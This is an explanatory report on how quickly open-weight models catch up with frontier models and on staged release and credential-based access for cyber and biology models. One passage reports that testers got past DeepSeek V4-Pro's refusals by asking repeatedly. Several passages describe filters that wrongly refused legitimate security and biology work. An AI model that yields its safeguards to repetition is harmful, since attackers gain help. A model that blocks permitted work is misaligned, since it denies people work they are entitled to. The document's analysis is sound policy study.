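In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, giving it some of the stronger model's skill without repeating the research behind it. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Followers also read published papers, pick up rumours and study how leading models behave. Just knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to put their effort.

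If followers can skip much of the exploration, they should spend a larger share of their research computing on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. Even MiniMax's share might be as low as 12% without its Hailuo models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Denain and Wu consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive, so it is still unknown how much of the catching up comes from copying.

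Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a laboratory that restricts its model to a few vetted partners makes it harder to copy. Such a laboratory may keep its lead longer than one that sells access to everybody.

### How far the free models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each major open-weight model's score on a common index to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Earlier gaps included 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, with no steady trend. After release, the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's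 had reached 93 days by 3 December.

Other groups have used different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists average gaps of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Two further measurements concern hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, while *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses tests run by its publisher, the British government's AI Security Institute.

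| Measurement | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The general figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. This may be because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

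AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. It cautions that these newer results do not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large advances of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

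A model that trails the frontier by half a year can still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users. Refusals gave little protection in AISI's tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro, because testers could get past them by asking again a few times.

### A restriction built into the weights

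Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit this danger by removing cyberattack material from the training text and reinforcement learning environments, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The decision was Moonshot's own, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* noted that the American review scheme reportedly did not cover open models in August.

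Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills had a real but limited effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

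Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so leaving material out of the new training data could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. General programming skill probably also carries over to hacking, since both require understanding how code behaves and where it fails.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would raise the upper limit of what open models can do in cyberattacks, a narrower aim than making the model harmless. By its own count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The released Kimi model scored lower and the uncut version would have scored higher, so Moonshot met its aim on this test. But an attacker can download the DeepSeek model instead, and any developer that publishes a stronger one raises the limit for everybody.

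This restriction remains in place after the model is downloaded, but someone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power could still train the missing skill back in. The 90.5% result indicates how much there is to regain.

### How long one company's gate can hold

Free models have usually matched a closed model's general ability two to six months after it went on sale, and recently its hacking ability after four to seven months. These periods start at public release, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company used a model internally for three months before selling access, and a free equivalent arrived four months later, outsiders would have waited seven months for it.

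Restricting the model for longer would help only if competitors did the same, because once another company sells an equally capable model, developers trying to catch up can learn from that one instead.

The American order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5. By 4 November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. Even if the order had remained in force, it would have denied foreigners that level of general ability for less than five months. It might have withheld the strongest hacking skills for longer.

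Such short delays depend on companies like Moonshot and Amazon paying for training runs and giving away the results. If they stopped, a small organisation would have to wait until it could afford its own run, which could take years at the slower rates in the formula.

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. A few months may be enough to fix many software flaws, but would help much less against a biological weapon, because a vaccine or better protective equipment could take far longer to produce and distribute.

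## Staged release

Competitors usually match a new model within months, and staged release is an attempt to use that time well. A developer can stage a release by size, publishing small versions before large ones, or by audience, starting with a few trusted partners. It can also stage by function, letting everyone use the model but opening some abilities later or only to some users. A fourth option is to stage by strength of safeguards, launching with strict misuse filters and relaxing them as the developer learns which requests are harmless. OpenAI staged GPT-2 mainly by size in 2019. Anthropic staged its Mythos models by audience in April 2026, and by function and safeguards from June.

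### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. The model could continue a prompt with a page of fairly coherent prose, although users often needed several tries and some passages described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model and publish a much smaller one. It feared that people would use the full version to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do.

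OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months. Size here means the number of parameters, or weights.

| Stage (2019) | Parameters | Share of full model | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First report, template contract for sharing models |
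| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Stronger detector, updated report |

Between stages, OpenAI shared the larger versions with research partners at four universities and institutes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the contract. Partners could use the model only for approved research, had to report every four weeks, and had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

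The partners' results influenced the later stages. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model on four extremist ideologies and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for each. OpenAI's best detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on without other evidence.

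OpenAI also watched online forums and found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical understanding, but nobody writing the code for it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring would miss governments and sophisticated criminals. The monitoring also does not show that withholding the model prevented any harm, since would-be propagandists might have had little use for GPT-2 even if OpenAI had published everything in February.

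Many researchers objected from the start. Packt collected early reactions, including Anima Anandkumar's complaint that OpenAI was spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, was more sympathetic. He estimated that copying the model would cost about $100,000, including trial and error, and take at least a couple of months. The delay would give people time to prepare, much as security researchers warn a software maker before they publish a flaw. But he thought the most likely abuser was a foreign government, which could easily afford to copy the model, while small organisations that might have built defences could not. He did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

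By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By the end of the month, two Brown University students had published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, offered the model to anyone who wanted to build on it. Vanya Cohen, one of the two students, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for spotting their own output. Others had trained larger models by November, but OpenAI still completed its staged release to give future developers a full example to study.

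In practice, the delay for the full model therefore lasted about six months, and OpenAI controlled only part of it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington took a similar staged approach to releasing their model, Grover. The GPT-2 case is better evidence that a staged release can change researchers' habits than that it can stop an attacker.

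In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) reports that Jack Clark, who worked on the decision at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, has compared it to a trade that is right about the market but wrong about the timing. A developer quoted by Willison (2026) spent about $73 to train a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of standard tests, compared with $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

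### From closed to open

Irene Solaiman, who was lead author on OpenAI's report, later distinguished six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted through a simple interface, available to other programs through an API, downloadable, and fully open with training data and code. More open models are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but harder to control. Closed models concentrate power in the companies that own them.

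Staged release doesn't fit neatly on this scale because it moves a model through the other levels. GPT-2 went from closed to downloadable one size at a time. In 2022, Stability AI planned to move Stable Diffusion, an image generator, from hosted access to published weights, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the first stage began. Solaiman also separates who gets access from how they get it, so a developer can offer a download to a few people or a hosted model to everyone.

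Solaiman found no standard interval between stages, but noted that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. Among the models she tracked through 2022, restricted access became more common after GPT-2, especially for large companies' most powerful systems.

### What a head start can achieve

Today the argument for staged release is more about software flaws than fake news. Defenders who get a powerful model first can find and repair flaws that attackers do not yet know about. Their advantage lasts until attackers get an equally capable model from a rival developer, a free release or a leak. Defenders need to use that time to repair flaws as well as find them, since attackers can still exploit a flaw that has not been repaired.

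Suppose Lantern, the imaginary flaw-finding model, discovers 1,000 flaws on its first day. Its maker's partners maintain 70% of the affected software, and every 60 days they fix half of the flaws that remain in their share. If *N* is the number of flaws, *s* the partners' share and *h* the half-life in days, the number fixed after *t* days is

*F*(*t*) = *N* × *s* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*))

After 90 days, the partners have fixed about 450 flaws and 550 remain. Of those, 300 are in software that no partner maintains.

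| Situation | Fixed when attackers catch up | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of 90 days | 450 | 550 |
| Lead of 45 days | 280 | 720 |
| Lead of 45 days, repairs twice as fast | 450 | 550 |
| Lead of 180 days | 610 | 390 |
| Lead of 90 days, partners maintain 90% | 580 | 420 |

If rivals catch up on day 45 and sell the same ability to everyone, attackers can search for about 720 open flaws, rather than the 550 that would remain on day 90. Partners will still have fixed 450 flaws by day 90, but about 170 of those fixes will come after attackers can start searching. Halving the repair time would bring the number open on day 45 back down to about 550. Because partners hold only 70% of the software, even an unlimited lead would leave 300 flaws open.

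The calculation overstates how well defenders do in one respect, because it counts a flaw as fixed once a patch exists. Users may take months to install the patch, and attackers can study it to learn what was wrong.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put staged release into practice on 7 April 2026 with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as able to outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. For example, it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan a general release.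 It offered these organisations up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

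The record is clearer for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the programs' maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that period had barely begun. Some repair flaws without announcing it. Many were overloaded, and a few asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

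The proportion of reported flaws known to be patched rose only from 6% in May to 12% by 2 November, which suggests that the short time was not the main cause. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws of every severity and 97 patched in May. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, 2026). The number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460.

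Even if all 629 patches had gone to the flaws reported by May, 61% of those flaws would still have been open 164 days later. That implies a half-life of roughly 230 days or more, nearly four times the 60 days assumed for Lantern. At that rate, Lantern's partners would fix about 170 flaws in 90 days instead of 450. The true rate may be better, since some repairs go unrecorded and some reports are false alarms or concern flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

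Companies repairing their own code seem to work much faster than volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Those flaws may have been easier than the ones Mythos Preview found, but the contrast suggests that a shortage of people to check and repair code was holding back open-source security more than lack of access to the best model was.

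Outsiders have questioned the results and criticised the lack of detail. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to take its data on trust. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found only 27 fixed flaws on Anthropic's public list nearly three weeks after its launch, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 security advisories. The list also omitted the one flaw that the original announcement had identified by its official number.

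Anthropic has since added that flaw and dozens of others. It also publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding before revealing the details, so outsiders can later check that it did not alter its claims. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94% of them real. Anthropic hired those firms, but a false report would also waste the time of maintainers, who have no reason to protect the company. The evidence that the model found thousands of real flaws is now strong, but it is less clear whether other models could have found most of them.

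### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the November hold

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project, many of them in power, water and healthcare, from more than 15 countries. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It wrote that it did not yet have safeguards good enough to release such a model to the public and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

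One week later, Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed how quickly the company had expanded access from a handful of users. Anthropic released the filtered Fable 5 to everybody and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter account of the launch, adds that Fable 5's filters also flag requests for help with building cutting-edge AI.

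Anthropic changed its position only in part. It had said that it needed safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to obstruct defenders. Fable 5's filters were strong but not very precise, and the company expected them to divert some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Anthropic thus released most of the model's abilities nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, but made work somewhat harder for honest security researchers outside the selected group. A government order interrupted access to both models three days after the launch.

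Anthropic tightened its policy again on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), the pause is to last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful activity. Models already on sale remain available.

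Filters that are adequate for one model may not be enough for a stronger one, because each dangerous request that gets through can do more damage. The hold also differs from an ordinary first stage because it lasts until a condition is met and has no set end date. Anthropic sets the standard and decides when it has met it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents such steps as the beginning of a framework that should become law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that responsible behaviour by a leading company puts pressure on the others.

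How much protection the hold gives depends on whether competitors follow. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a competitor sells an equally capable model with weaker filters in February, Anthropic's hold will have given defenders about two months.

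### Objections to staging

Critics of both GPT-2 and Glasswing point out that people outside the chosen group remain exposed. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the strongest tools, but by June it had admitted only about 200 to Glasswing. It says it chose them for their reach. When the maintainers of a widely used program repair a flaw, they protect everyone who installs the update. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

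This is a good reply for popular software but not for a hospital that depends on an obscure program with one part-time maintainer. Admitting more partners would help, but each one makes a leak more likely, a trade-off that Solaiman and colleagues identified in 2019. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose the partners, partly so that testers would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing.

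A restricted preview is also good publicity. Some researchers called the withholding of GPT-2 a stunt, and a former OpenAI policy lead later reopened the argument (Fortune, 2025). Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic public relations move. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its November hold, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Amodei openly relies on such rewards to spread safety practices. He asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy it.

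A restriction can benefit a company and also protect people, so the company's benefit does not show whether the danger is real. Verifying the developer's claims about a withheld model is a harder problem, because outsiders need access to test them. Outsiders can count the flaws the developer reports, but they cannot easily check whether a cheaper public model would have found them too. Giving a few independent testers access from the first day would largely solve this, at little extra risk.

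Stages can also become permanent. OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 to the public in full, but Anthropic never did so with Mythos Preview. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into the highest of three standing access tiers, which made an emergency measure part of its ordinary product range. Anthropic can fairly answer that Fable 5 gave the public most of the same abilities within weeks, and that a tool for writing attacks does not become harmless with time. But the reason for withholding such a tool weakens once anyone can download an equivalent. A developer could reduce the risk of a stage becoming permanent by stating at the start which event will open the next one, such as the release of a comparable open-weight model or the repair of a set share of known flaws. OpenAI came close to this in 2019, when it listed the likelihood of replication among the factors in its decisions.

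A stage can also open too soon. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after saying that adequate safeguards did not exist. Its rivals were weeks or months behind at the time. Published conditions for opening each stage would also make such decisions easier to judge.

### Preparing everyone else

All of these objections assume that the interval is useful mainly to people who have the new model. The policy researcher Helen Toner thinks it has wider uses. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* rejects attempts to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation indefinitely. The cost of reaching any fixed ability keeps falling, so a government trying to contain it would have to monitor ever more people with ever smaller machines. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of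 land.

Toner would treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer". The buffer begins when experts can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do and ends when that ability becomes widely available. Governments and companies can lengthen it by forecasting earlier or by modestly delaying wide release. For this reason, Toner supports keeping frontier models private for a while, and so does not oppose staging as such.

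The difference is in who acts during the delay. Few of the measures Toner suggests require access to the restricted model. Electricity and water companies could overhaul their security and plan how to recover from a major attack. Governments could prepare for biological threats by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and investing in vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as sketches, not expert recommendations. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also presents adaptation as necessary alongside controls on what models can do.

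The patching figures support this approach. If maintainers take many months to repair known flaws, finding more flaws does little for the public, and measures that don't depend on a particular patch become more valuable. Anthropic's May update recommended several, including safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs for detecting intruders. In the Lantern example, these would give users some protection against attacks on any of the 550 unrepaired flaws, including the 300 in software that no partner maintains.

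Adaptation also has limits. A large utility may need years to replace old equipment, and Toner accepts that very fast progress, or several new threats at once, could overwhelm the strategy. She also applies it only to misuse by people, because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of living with machines more capable than humans. Trusted partners can preview a model as soon as it is ready, but preparing everyone else takes longer and has to begin while the model is only predicted.

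## Access by credential: identity checks, tiers and vetting

Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners itself, but choosing everyone who needs the strongest security tools this way would not be practical. Under a credential scheme, people apply for access instead of waiting to be invited. Applicants prove something about themselves, the developer or a contractor checks the proof, and the model then stops refusing certain requests from their accounts. The developer usually keeps records of what they do and can cancel their access. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such schemes for security work and for biology.

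### From application to unlocked model

Suppose the bank's engineer wants Lantern to write a working attack to confirm that a flaw in the bank's software is real. If Lantern's makers copied OpenAI's procedure for individuals, the engineer would submit a photo of a government ID, which Persona, an outside company, would process (Willison, 2026). The bank could apply instead. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company fills in a form, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself.

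After approval, an administrator still has to turn on the access for particular staff or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the engineer would usually also have to switch it on before making a request. Everyone else at the bank keeps the ordinary filters.

A misuse filter may block a request, or the main model may refuse it because of its training. Approval for trusted access relaxes the filters, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). To change the trained refusals, OpenAI produces separate models that accept more security work.

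The developer also needs to see what approved users do. Members of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* must normally let Anthropic retain their data, and people must be able to review requests that automated systems flag. Organisations already exempt from retention for Anthropic's strongest models can keep that exemption for internal work. OpenAI handles retention separately from approval, but it generally requires an additional safety-processing system before a project that stores no data can use its most restricted security model.

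Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Administrative mistakes can also interrupt access. If a company on one of the higher tiers gives access to more people than its tier allows, all its workspaces lose access until the company is back within the limit.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began the programme as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions meant to stop attackers had also hindered defenders. Under the pilot, individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and a few organisations could ask for more permissive models. OpenAI expected other developers, including makers of open-weight models, to offer similar abilities soon, and wanted defenders to start using them first.

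The first specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, followed on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4-Cyber refused less often than GPT-5.4 and could examine compiled software for flaws without the source code. OpenAI planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them.

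OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that no central authority should decide who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI therefore promised to use objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and to automate decisions over time. Its new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, nevertheless went first to a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had joined the programme. Eight were large banks or investment firms, and most of the others were technology and security companies. Government testers in the United States and Britain also received the model.

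In May, OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber and published examples of how the model at each access level would respond. The first request was for a working attack on a known flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered a scanner or repair instructions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the attack and a vulnerable program to test it on. The second request was to run the attack against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access would not do this, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for it and tested the tool on a local copy. OpenAI said it designed GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. OpenAI would still block requests to steal passwords or deploy malware, even from approved defenders.

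Defenders were still complaining of frequent refusals in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). That month OpenAI divided the programme, now part of its Daybreak security products, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends that most defenders use Daybreak Blue, which relaxes the safeguards on general models. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI trained that model to be more skilled and to refuse less often, so the credential now controlled access to greater ability as well as looser safeguards.

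By the end of November, the difference between the tiers had grown. Individuals can apply only for Blue, which reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models but leaves the standard filters on the newest ones, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Reduced refusals on those two require Red, which only organisations can apply for, and GPT-6 Cyber requires both Red and a separate approval. An independent researcher who passes every check therefore gets the same refusals from the newest models as an unvetted customer. OpenAI is working to extend reduced refusals on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, to Blue.

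The criteria have also become less objective than OpenAI promised in April. OpenAI now considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, as well as identity, risk and intended use. A large security vendor can show this ability much more easily than a newcomer.

### Anthropic's tiers, and the stricter rules for biology

Until October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access and covered the Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three levels and includes the stronger Mythos models. People still don't need to join the program to review code or patch known flaws with the public models.

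| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations | Malware analysis, checking flaws and patches, on some models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security testing, newest models, specialised models |
| Anthropic Defense | Individuals, organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attacks |
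| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations | Everyday biology research, with stricter monitoring |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations | Advanced biology, with more capable models for some |

Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. The evidence required for Red Team access depends on the type of applicant. An established testing firm needs one recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates and a recent example of its work. A company's internal team must document its security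 programme and its members' skills. Anthropic reviews every new application for the Specialized tier with the US government and gives no target date for a decision.

According to Anthropic's October guide to the *Cyber Verification Program*, the company may refuse an organisation if it cannot confirm what the organisation does, or if it worries that someone could divert the capabilities or legally compel the organisation to share its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those organisations may pass the capabilities on. Anthropic could therefore refuse an honest security firm because of its clients or the country it operates in.

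The biology programmes focus more on institutions. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a family of models for life-science research, including genomics, drug chemistry and planning experiments. During the preview, applicants had to show a clear public benefit, strong governance and secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Request access* form. They also had to name a person accountable for safety. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that the company opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September.

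OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two tiers. Discovery handles tasks such as reading literature, analysing data and interpreting protocols. Research covers frontier biological work and requires a further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery users, whom it has vetted less, more strictly than Research users. There is a separate route for laboratories at American universities, but none for biologists working alone.

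OpenAI also offers organisations its general models with fewer refusals of biology requests. Under the terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the customer must confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees the access. It must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's liability if use in breach of the terms harms a third party. OpenAI can suspend the service without a refund.

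These conditions make an employer responsible for monitoring its own staff, which an outside company can't easily do. They also explain why individuals cannot join. The caution hinders legitimate research, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some scientists.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and few exceptions, which let it launch weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a precise filter, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It then rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses. The August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, according to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs. Vetted researchers can also join the Life Sciences Verification Program, but only by invitation. The narrower filter probably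 helped more biologists than the credential did, because they didn't have to do anything to benefit from it.

### What the checks can predict

A credential check can cover identity, competence, institution, purpose or character. Identity is the easiest to check automatically, but knowing who someone is reveals little about what they intend. Identity checks are mainly useful after misuse, because the developer can recognise a banned person who applies again and investigators know whom to look for. This should deter people who fear punishment, but not those willing to use a stolen document.

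Competence is also fairly easy to document. Anthropic accepts professional certificates, conference talks and published research. A skilled tester is less likely to damage a system by accident and better able to judge the model's output. But skill is no evidence of good intentions, and a malicious expert can do more with Lantern than a malicious beginner. Requiring competence may therefore exclude beginners who would have done little harm and admit experts who could do the most.

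An institution has something to lose, and a good one controls who has access and notices odd behaviour. Registration documents and security audits show that an institution exists and has procedures, but not that its managers follow them. A large institution such as a bank can afford a team to watch its users, but it also has more staff who might misuse an account.

Purpose is more relevant, but an applicant can easily lie about it. A stated purpose becomes more useful when the developer compares it with the account's later requests. If the bank's engineer said the access was for testing the bank's payment software and then spent a week attacking a hospital's login page, the developer could see the mismatch, but only if it had kept logs.

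For security testing, the decisive fact is whether the target's owner has given permission. Anthropic asks internal teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but this relies on the teams' word. In OpenAI's published GPT-5.5-Cyber example, the request contains an internet address and no proof that the user may attack it. A developer could first ask the user to place a code on the target site to show that they control it, as companies that issue website certificates do. This would cover many simple cases, though a tester hired to examine an entire network would need a more flexible check.

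Good character is the hardest quality to establish, so checks look for evidence of bad character. Anthropic requires organisations in its two higher tiers to attest that they carry out background checks, which leaves the task to employers. The US government itself checks people who handle the most dangerous pathogens. The FBI searches official records for facts that bar a person under federal law, such as a felony conviction. Such a search should wrongly refuse few people, but a trained insider without a record would pass.

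A record of good behaviour under observation probably predicts safe use better than anything on the application form. A developer could give new users narrow permissions and widen them after months of ordinary work. An attacker could still behave well until the permissions widened, but doing so would take time and leave records.

### Ten offenders among 100,000 applicants

Suppose 100,000 people apply for unrestricted access to Lantern, and ten of them plan to attack someone. The vetting stops 90% of the would-be attackers and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest applicants. It therefore admits one would-be attacker and refuses about 5,000 people, only nine of whom planned an attack.

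If *p* is the share of applicants who are malicious, *d* the share of them that the vetting stops and *f* the share of honest applicants that it refuses, the number of honest people refused for each offender stopped is

*R* = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*d* × *p*)

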